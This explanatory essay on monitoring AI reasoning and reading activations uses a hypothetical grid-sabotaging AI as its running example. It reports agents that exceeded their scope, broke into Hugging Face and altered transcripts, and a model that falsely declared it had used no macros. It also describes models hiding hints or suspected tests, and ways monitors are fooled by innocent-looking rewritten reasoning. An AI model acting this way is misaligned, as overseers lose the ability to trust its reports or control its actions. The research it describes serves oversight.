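Models' written reasoning has often been surprisingly explicit. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing it. One model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to, so researchers could tell that someone had planted instructions on a page it was reading. Researchers have also found models reasoning about how to make their aims look like ones people approve of. In such a case, a CoT monitor might warn people before the model has done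 anything wrong.

OpenAI found unsanctioned subgoals when it reviewed its own training runs. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. Nobody had authorised that intermediate step, and the finished post would have looked exactly as requested. An AI that removes the dispatchers' override to reduce outages does something similar.

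Models also write that they think they are being tested. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it. The model misbehaved in none, but it said in more than 80 that it suspected a test. Such a suspicion isn't misbehaviour, but it is useful to know about. If the grid AI behaved perfectly in a simulation but wrote that the grid was obviously simulated, the operators would have learned less from the simulation than they thought.

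Reading the reasoning can occasionally catch an honest error too. The AI might write "assume all substations have the standard relays", and an engineer who saw that line could check whether they do.

### What a model has to write down

It may seem odd that a model would write down an intention it ought to hide. Korbak and colleagues explain this partly by how developers train reasoning models. The training mostly rewards the final result, so the CoT is under much less pressure than the answer to look good. (What happens when developers do reward or penalise the CoT is a matter for a later section.)

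A stronger reason is that nearly all leading models are transformers, networks in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. If a model has 100 layers, no chain of calculations can pass through more than 100 before the model produces its next piece of text, however long the input is. To continue the chain, the model has to feed that text back in at the bottom. Over 1,000 pieces of text, a chain could in principle pass through 100,000 layers, but it has to go through written text each time it returns to the bottom.

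On sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. Korbak and colleagues call this the *externalized reasoning property*. The architecture guarantees only the first of these. A model could in theory give ordinary words private meanings, but today's models first learned from enormous amounts of human writing and mostly still use language as people do.

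Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for trusting a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, necessity and propensity. Necessity applies when a model can't plan a certain kind of sabotage without writing. If people can also understand what it writes, a transcript with no trace of such a plan is good evidence that there was none. Propensity is the tendency of models to think out loud even on tasks they could do silently, so a monitor can also catch plans that a model didn't need to write down.

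A model's propensity to write down its reasoning is enough to catch misbehaviour but not to rule it out. If the grid AI could have planned its sabotage silently, a clean transcript could mean either that it had no such plan or that it had one and didn't write it down. The first is more likely if the AI has written down its plans in the past, but that habit can change. A model might realise that somebody reads its reasoning, or training might reward it for writing less. Necessity, where the model can't carry out a plan without writing down its reasoning, doesn't depend on the model's cooperation in the same way, so only necessity could support a strong claim of safety. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore requires developers to establish that a model could not cause a catastrophe without its written reasoning. How much models can do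 without it can change, and it rose sharply with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in UK AISI's tests.

No current model could produce 4,000 coordinated steps without writing a great deal, but it may not have to write about the sabotage. Once the plan exists, adding one connection in step 2,317 might take a single short thought. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, the CoT might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. The operators are more likely to catch the sabotage if it is itself difficult, for instance if the connection has to survive the simulations, stay unused for months and fit in with changes elsewhere in the plan. The unsanctioned subgoal is probably easier to find, since the AI would have to analyse years of outages to conclude that dispatchers cause some of them.

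Researchers can check part of this even when there is no misbehaviour to find. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) starts from difficult tasks that a model has solved, so the necessary reasoning must have happened somewhere. Another AI then rates the CoT for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning that led to the answer). If the CoT for the grid plan scored low on coverage, the operators would have reason to think that much of the reasoning took place outside it.

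### When the reasoning leaves something out

Critics object that the CoT may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, a problem researchers call unfaithfulness. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) argues that there is no particular reason why the written reasoning must match the process inside the network, and reports experiments in which it often didn't.

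Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. According to a Japanese explainer, 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), Claude's reasoning was on average about 1.4 times as long when it left out the hint, and it often went through the options one by one as if it had worked out the answer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a further experiment, Anthropic trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the setups they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

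METR replied in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. A model can use a hint that the answer is B without any working, so it has no need to write about the hint. METR made the hints harder, so that a model had to do a calculation to use them. When the calculation was too complex for the model to do without writing it out, it almost always appeared in the CoT.

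In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Google DeepMind researchers led by Scott Emmons distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer the model already has from reasoning that computes the answer. When they made the bad behaviour from earlier experiments difficult enough to require computation, the models revealed it in their reasoning. Models could learn to hide their intentions from a monitor, but only with substantial help, such as a detailed strategy written by a person.

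A monitor can also succeed when the reasoning is unfaithful, or when nobody knows whether it is. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a model changed its answers when told that an expert favoured a wrong option. A monitor correctly classified all 22 transcripts in a test where half contained a changed answer. Yet the researchers could not find a place inside the model that selectively controlled the behaviour, so they could not say whether the written reasoning described the behaviour's real cause. The monitor had a great advantage because the researchers had given it the correct answers, whereas nobody can give the operators' monitor a correct version of the grid plan.

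These replies are convincing for misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought, but less so for simple acts that are harmful because of their purpose. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a Science News article, reported that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Shiromani and Richter's experiment tested the 23% of cases in which only the reasoning had exposed the cheating. They had a separate AI replace the agent's reasoning with an innocent account of the same work, leaving every command and result unchanged. In a sample of these cases, the monitor's detection rate fell from 96% to 4%. In a random sample of all the cheating that the first monitor had caught, the same treatment reduced detection only from 98% to 73%.

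A neutral paraphrase lowered detection only from 91% to 85%, so editing alone doesn't explain the drop. The new text described the agent's actions about as accurately as the original did, and misled only about the reasons for them. Telling the monitor to be suspicious hardly helped, and showing it examples of the deception raised detection to only 20%. Information from outside the transcript helped much more.

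Shiromani and Richter also told live agents to cheat and to describe their work innocently. The monitor caught all 127 cheats when its threshold was set separately for each model, using that model's honest work. So the collapse is a warning about what the monitor depends on, not evidence that agents now routinely escape it. For the grid, it suggests that the operators should check facts the AI did not supply. For example, they could ask the maintenance department whether anyone needs a remote connection at that substation.

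### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 investigators had to use agents' reasoning to reconstruct a real incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, running them as agents in sandboxes without the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat.

On 8 July the agents reached the internet through a flaw in a shared software service, which they also used as an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, and connected it with the break-in the next day.

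Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' original reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

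The transcripts left little doubt that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

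The reasoning also gave investigators evidence about motive that the break-in could not. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified about 60% as mainly wanting to learn how the automatic scorer worked, apparently so that they could fool it, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and it found the two motives hard to separate. Someone who saw only the actions might conclude that the agents were stealing answers, and OpenAI reported that they were looking for solutions online.

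A monitor might therefore have had plenty of evidence to flag. OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI mainly used such monitoring on the coding agents its staff worked with, and less on research runs like these. Henry therefore says the breach wasn't a case of monitoring being tried and failing.

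The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote so openly. But OpenAI had revised and greatly expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so testing it on that incident can't show how well it will do on the next one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June a conventional security tool had raised an alert about an earlier stage of the agents' activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In October METR reported further gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps that affect its live safeguards, but that METR has not verified this.

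The transcripts were not a perfect record either. Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read them, and worked together on ways to falsify the record of their actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts had been altered in places. All the alterations it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones it missed. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different logs, since OpenAI was describing a wider review that included earlier training runs.

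The agents showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests they may have learned that they didn't need to, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. This helped the investigators, because the least reliable part of the record was the record of actions, which people usually trust more than the reasoning. The grid operators could compare the AI's reasoning with its actions, but they would need a log of those actions that the AI cannot change.

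Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents read them, and relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agent being described, and one did not state explicitly that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident of noticing if it had.

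METR couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Henry searched both reports for mentions of the model's activations and found none.

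## What can be caught by reading the AI's activations?

A language model has to compute activations to produce any word, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face had activations whatever they wrote or left out. If the grid AI decides in one short thought to add a connection at step 2,317, and never writes the thought down, something in its activations still has to lead to that step. Henry argues that a model must represent a concept before it can act on it or avoid it, and that people can sometimes read the representation.

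A model also doesn't compose its activations for a reader. It writes its chain of thought in words, and a model that has learned from human writing has learned a good deal about how words strike people. Ordinary training gives it no comparable reason to make its activations look innocent. (Training it against a tool that reads them could, as a later section explains.)

Ordinary training gives an AI no reason to make its activations legible. A model with 100 layers and 8,000 numbers in each would compute 800,000 numbers for every token (a word or word fragment). Nobody can read those directly, so every method needs a tool to translate them, and the tool can be wrong.

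### Linear probes

A probe looks for one property, such as deception. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from one layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

If the score *s* exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The weights belong to the probe, and the model itself doesn't change.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, the probe's weights were 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, and the threshold was 2. While the grid AI describes an honest step, its activations might be 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the probe raises no alarm. At step 2,317 the activations might be 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The score is then 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.7, which triggers an alarm.

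Researchers find the weights from labelled examples. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a well-known deception probe that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained in 2025. Apollo gave a model simple factual statements with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. It cut the last five words from each statement and trained the probe to identify which instruction the model had received, using the activations at the last few remaining tokens. To judge a new answer, the probe averages its score over the whole answer. Its threshold is the score that only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers exceed.

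Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at that threshold. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%. For the grid operators, if 10% of plans contained sabotage and the probe performed equally well on them, a plan it didn't flag would have a 0.4% chance of containing sabotage at 96% recall, compared with 2.9% at 73.2% recall.

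A linear probe takes very little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations, so the operators could apply one to all 4,000 steps. It might flag the step where the AI calls the new connection a maintenance port while representing that description as false, but it would not reveal what the connection was for. It would have nothing to detect in the honest error, because the AI believes what it writes about the old substations. It could also easily miss the unsanctioned subgoal, because an AI can remove the dispatchers' override without lying to anyone.

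### Lies on request and lies from training

Apollo trained its probe on a model that had been told to lie. The operators are worried about an AI that lies for its own reasons, and researchers have none to test on. Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI tried to approximate one by training models to keep a secret.

Researchers first tested four lie detectors on 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that lied when instructed to. All four were better at detecting lies by more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One learned to treat its user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information.

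On these models the probes did much worse. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 50%. An Apollo-style probe fell from 85% to 52%. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied, fell from 81% to 65%. An AI that read the chain of thought reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the chain of thought revealed the model's belief. They concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

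A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may be something narrower than deception. In a forum post, *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes had an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. This means that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one about nine times in ten. On two other deception datasets, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends fitting probes to particular kinds of deception instead of looking for one that detects them all.

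In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained on far more varied data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half the transcripts contain a statement that the model has reason to think false. They also replaced the single weighted sum with larger probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

Researchers tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to carry out a second, harmful one. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Instead of having the agent answer, they supplied "No" and then "Yes" and compared the probe's scores for the two. In one set of environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read the agent's actions. The gap was much larger with thresholds that allowed 1%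 false alarms. On one model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a powerful text monitor did, at a small fraction of the cost.

These are the strongest results for deception probes so far, but the competing monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that probes beat chain-of-thought monitoring. The agents were also, again, following instructions. And at a 1% false-alarm rate per step, an entirely honest rewrite of 4,000 steps would still set off about 40 alarms.

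In a second experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could distinguish two models that deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, when only one of them has it. No one could do this from the text alone. They used eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had typically reached an AUROC of about 75%. The new probes scored between 90% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on two more, and 63% on the last. Oddly, a much simpler method did about as well on the typical model, which was to ask the model whether it had answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No".

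Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when its instructions identified the user as a business customer, but only 2% when they identified a free user. The researchers suggest that in its free-service role the model in some sense "believes" that it has no hidden goal. If the grid AI formed its harmful aim only when it recognised the live grid, the operators could probe it throughout the simulations and find nothing.

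### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to list the concepts in a model's activations without anyone choosing them beforehand.

Most of the numbers help represent many concepts, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that this lets a model express more concepts than it has neurons, the units that produce the numbers. Anthropic has made this kind of research a priority since its founding.

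A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector *h*, the full list of numbers at one layer, from a few patterns out of a very large collection:

$$h \approx f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_md_m$$

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards rebuilding the activations accurately but makes nearly all the *f* values zero for any one token. Researchers, or an AI working for them, name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. They can also turn the feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

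For step 2,317, the operators might get a list with features for electrical maintenance, remote login and concealment. The concealment feature would give them a reason to investigate a step nobody had suspected. But a feature shows that a concept is present, and reveals little about what the AI is doing with it. For example, an AI also has to represent a concealed connection when it checks its own work for security holes. The names given to features can mislead too. Henry recalls that in 2021 researchers found a neuron in an early language model that seemed to stand for one simple concept, until they tried a different dataset.

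The list would also be incomplete. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, those 30 million are at most 3% of the total.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then gave them lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team reports that it had expected probes built from the autoencoders' features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody expected, but advises researchers who already know what they are looking for to collect examples of it instead.

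### Tracing a circuit

Features become more informative when researchers can see how one leads to another. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with a feature for "capital" activates one for Austin. Researchers call such a chain a circuit. To trace one, they estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output and draw the strongest influences as a graph. They can test the graph by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

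Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph showed that the model had already computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this answer influenced its reply more strongly than the tool's result.

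A graph like that could help the operators judge motive. They might find that the connection in step 2,317 came from features for storm damage and remote substations, or from features for being shut down. But each graph covers only one output, and there are 4,000 steps. A graph also leaves out any feature missing from the list it is built from. The tests can be hard to interpret, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate. In 2025 Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that a model probably contains millions.

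### Activations described in words

Newer tools use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations as input alongside ordinary text and answer questions about the activations. The operators could give such a model the activations from step 2,317 and ask what the connection was for.

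People who question an activation oracle would have trouble knowing when to believe its answer, because it can invent a plausible one from the wording of the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found cases in which an oracle's stated confidence did not reflect its internal signs of uncertainty.

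Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector *h* in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

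$$\text{error} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector. Nobody can check directly whether a description is true, so the method assumes that a description contains real information if another model can rebuild the activations from it. The finished tools recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

If one copy of a model describes activations in text and another reconstructs them from that text, the two might develop a private code. In some early runs, the descriptions did become garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They then paraphrased the finished tool's descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered text, so most of the information was probably in the plain meaning of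 the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It answered 42 and never mentioned the reward, while the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. It became much more likely to give an odd number. (The set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear in the public version of the model.)

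The descriptions contain many false details. Some include quotations that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch these by checking the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several tokens.

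The other obstacle is the length of the descriptions. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes, so describing more than roughly 10,000 tokens is impractical. If the grid AI had written 2 million tokens of reasoning, a full description would be about a billion tokens long. The operators could inspect step 2,317, but they would need some other reason to pick it.

### What Claude thought and did not write

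Anthropic has read models' activations in its pre-release safety tests and describes this work in its reports on those tests, called system cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's 100 tempting scenarios, but it had usually written that it suspected a test, so researchers wanted to know how it would behave without that suspicion. They took the difference between its activations when a prompt called a scenario fictional and when it called the scenario real, and used it to push the model's activations away from "this is a test". According to Henry, the model then mentioned tests less often, and with some versions of the change it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Random changes of the same kind had neither effect.

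Google DeepMind's team takes this as evidence that the model chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Either way, the perfect score was a misleading guide to how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote its suspicion down, but in 2026 Anthropic found signs of suspicion that Claude had not stated. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, it did not blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

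In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of Claude's activations showed awareness of being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though Claude never wrote about it in that test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements moved in the right direction. Measured awareness rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of a test, and it fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The tool is therefore useful for comparing one test with another, but the 26% figure is not a reliable estimate of the true rate. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response and counted the response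 as aware if any of those tokens showed awareness. In the blackmail test, this method found less suspicion than Claude had openly expressed, because the sample often missed the passage where Claude expressed it.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports the case closest to sabotage. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning didn't mention this, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead it. The operators fear this kind of false label on a forbidden action at step 2,317, although here anyone who read the script could also have seen the lie.

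Timing can help show whether a deception was planned. When Opus 4.6 concealed its tool's wrong answer, the descriptions of its activations mentioned deception only at the token where it gave its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

Reading an AI's activations can also expose a mistaken assumption. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations showed that it had concluded, on weak evidence, that the user's first language was Russian, long before it wrote any Russian. This led Anthropic to a batch of faulty training data in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A similar reading might show that the grid AI assumes every substation has the standard relays. That would help only if the AI represented the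 assumption at all, and if whoever read the description knew about the old substations.

### An MRI for AI?

Amodei hopes that such methods will become something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a tendency to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. Like Yudkowsky, he doesn't much trust good behaviour under observation, and he compares testing an AI's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. In 2025 he said he would bet heavily that the scan would exist within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

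Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to understand AI models almost completely, but had given up that hope by 2025. He accepts that tests of behaviour are unreliable, but thinks interpretability has equally deep problems. The hardest is proving that something is absent. If researchers understand 99% of a model and find no deception, it could be in the remaining 1%, and no one has an independent record of the model's computation to check for what they missed. Models also seem to contain many messy rules for special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda expects the tools to be better at proving that a model is deceptive than at proving that it isn't, and doubts that any current line of research will make people highly confident about a superintelligent system. He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

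Nanda still thinks the research is worth doing. Rob Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with him, sums up his hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other methods to fill the gaps. Taken literally, that gives about an 81% chance of noticing an important concept at a single moment, such as the purpose of step 2,317. Henry quotes Nanda's description of interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", useful as long as it doesn't miss the same things as the other layers. The identical denials in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment are good evidence that interpretability can catch things a text monitor can't.

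The disagreement with Amodei is mainly about what a clean scan could establish. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team added the more practical complaint that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complicated environments, agents and long chains of thought. The team advised researchers to try simple methods first. The change to Sonnet 4.5's activations needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders had done no better.

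Results from 2026 weaken part of that complaint. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes worked on very large models acting as agents over many steps, and they worked better on the larger models than on the smallest. Long reasoning remains mostly untested, because only 5.5% of their training examples contained any, and for two of the three model families they removed the agents' earlier reasoning before applying the probes. Henry reports that the company Goodfire now claims it can understand most neurons in models with trillions of parameters. But Goodfire calls its audits preliminary, and the one graph it shows from a model that large is a hand-picked piece.

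None of this makes Amodei's scan easy to achieve by its 2027 target. In a test Anthropic published in May 2026, researchers gave a small model a single hidden motive that produced many odd habits, and an AI auditor had to find the motive. The auditor succeeded in less than 3% of attempts with older interpretability tools and in 12–15% with natural language autoencoders.

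## Can an agent be built so that its reasoning is readable from the start?

Probes, circuits and natural language autoencoders are all ways to find out how a model works after it has been trained. A transparent-by-design agent is an AI built so that people can read its goals, knowledge or reasoning steps without reverse engineering. The grid's old control software can already be read this way, but it is much harder to build a readable system that can plan a 4,000-step rewrite.

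Yudkowsky had little faith in reading AI systems, but in 2022 he listed conceptual legibility among the properties he would want in an AI limited to one bounded task. Such an AI would think, as far as possible, in concepts its operators can understand. He expects a powerful AI to form concepts unlike any that people use, and operators who don't share those concepts could inspect a dangerous thought without recognising it. An AI restarting the grid might have to choose a restart order that engineers can explain over a slightly faster one that relies on a pattern nobody has a name for.

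### Dividing the work into readable steps

In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, contrasted two ways to build an AI system. With outcome supervision, developers score the final result and adjust every part of the system to raise the score. With process supervision, developers judge whether each step is a sensible way to do that part of the work.

Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would help them. An AI trained on outcomes gives an answer, and the person has to wait to find out whether it was right. A process-based system might have one component find the relevant studies, another check whether each study used a placebo, and another weigh the results. Each task is short enough for a person to demonstrate and grade. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, this way. It also made tools that record every substep's inputs and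 outputs, so that a developer can find the substep that went wrong.

Ought calls this division of labour factored cognition. Each component also works without the larger context. A component that only calculates the load on the northern substations receives no information about how the plan affects dispatchers, so it has little opportunity to pursue an aim that involves them.

A component doesn't necessarily do the job its name suggests. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a component that looks like a model of the game because it calculates how the situation changes after each move. But DeepMind trained all the components together to win, so this one only has to produce numbers that help MuZero choose good moves, and those numbers need not correspond to anything on the board. Process supervision therefore works only if developers keep judging each component by how well it does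 its own job.

Tamera Lanham's proposal from the same year, externalised reasoning oversight, keeps a single language model but tries to make it do its reasoning in text. Lanham's proposal requires tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and overseers that read the reasoning. The experiments with hints, described earlier, are tests of this kind. Lanham had several ideas for designing a model that passes them.

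One idea was to use fewer layers, so that the model has to write its reasoning down sooner. Another was to have a second network try to predict the final answer from the model's activations while the model is still reasoning, and to train the model so that the prediction fails. If the answer can't be found in the activations halfway through, the rest of the text is less likely to be a rationalisation, though the model might instead learn to hide the answer from that particular network. Lanham called these ideas barely explored. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a later proposal, looks for designs that push more reasoning into text, partly to discourage developers from adopting designs that let models reason at length without writing anything down.

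Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, divides the work by role instead. In his open agency model, several AI systems propose plans, other systems criticise and compare them, people choose a plan with the systems' help, and further systems carry it out in small steps with a fixed budget and deadline. The operators would prompt the proposers with a goal, see the alternative plans, and discard most of them. If nine proposers did the work of step 900 in an ordinary way and the tenth chose something strange, the critics could look into why.

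An open agency has to write out its plans so that other components can act on them, and Drexler adds that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The plan is therefore readable, but the proposer's own reasoning may not be. Drexler stresses that he is describing roles and relationships, and that a model of any ability could fill any role. A proposer trying to insert a backdoor at step 2,317 could still write a clear, persuasive account of the maintenance port. The operators would depend for protection on critics that had no part in the scheme.

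People already use AI this way on a small scale. Drexler's example is travel planning, where a system suggests several trips, advises on the choice and then makes the reservations. He argues the same pattern can extend to building a factory or developing a drug.

### Networks trained to be interpretable

A more ambitious approach is to make the network itself readable. In a concept bottleneck model, the network has to express its input in concepts that people chose beforehand, and may use only those concepts to reach its answer:

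$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

Here *x* is the input, *c* is a list of scores for the concepts and *y* is the answer. A well-known version grades arthritis from knee X-rays. One part of the network scores features that doctors recognise, such as bone spurs, and the other part calculates the grade from those scores. If a doctor sees that the network has wrongly reported a spur, they can correct the score and the network recalculates the grade.

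A bottleneck for the grid might include "line overloaded", "storm expected" and "dispatcher has control". If the AI recommended a step because the last of these was false, the operators would see that. But somebody has to think of the concepts first, and a system restricted to existing concepts can't easily use the unfamiliar ones that might make its plan valuable. The scores can also carry extra information. If training rewards only the final answer, the network might learn to score the same amount of bone spur as 0.81 or 0.83 to pass on something else about the X-ray.

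Researchers at OpenAI let the network form its own concepts but restricted how it could connect them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the models' weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

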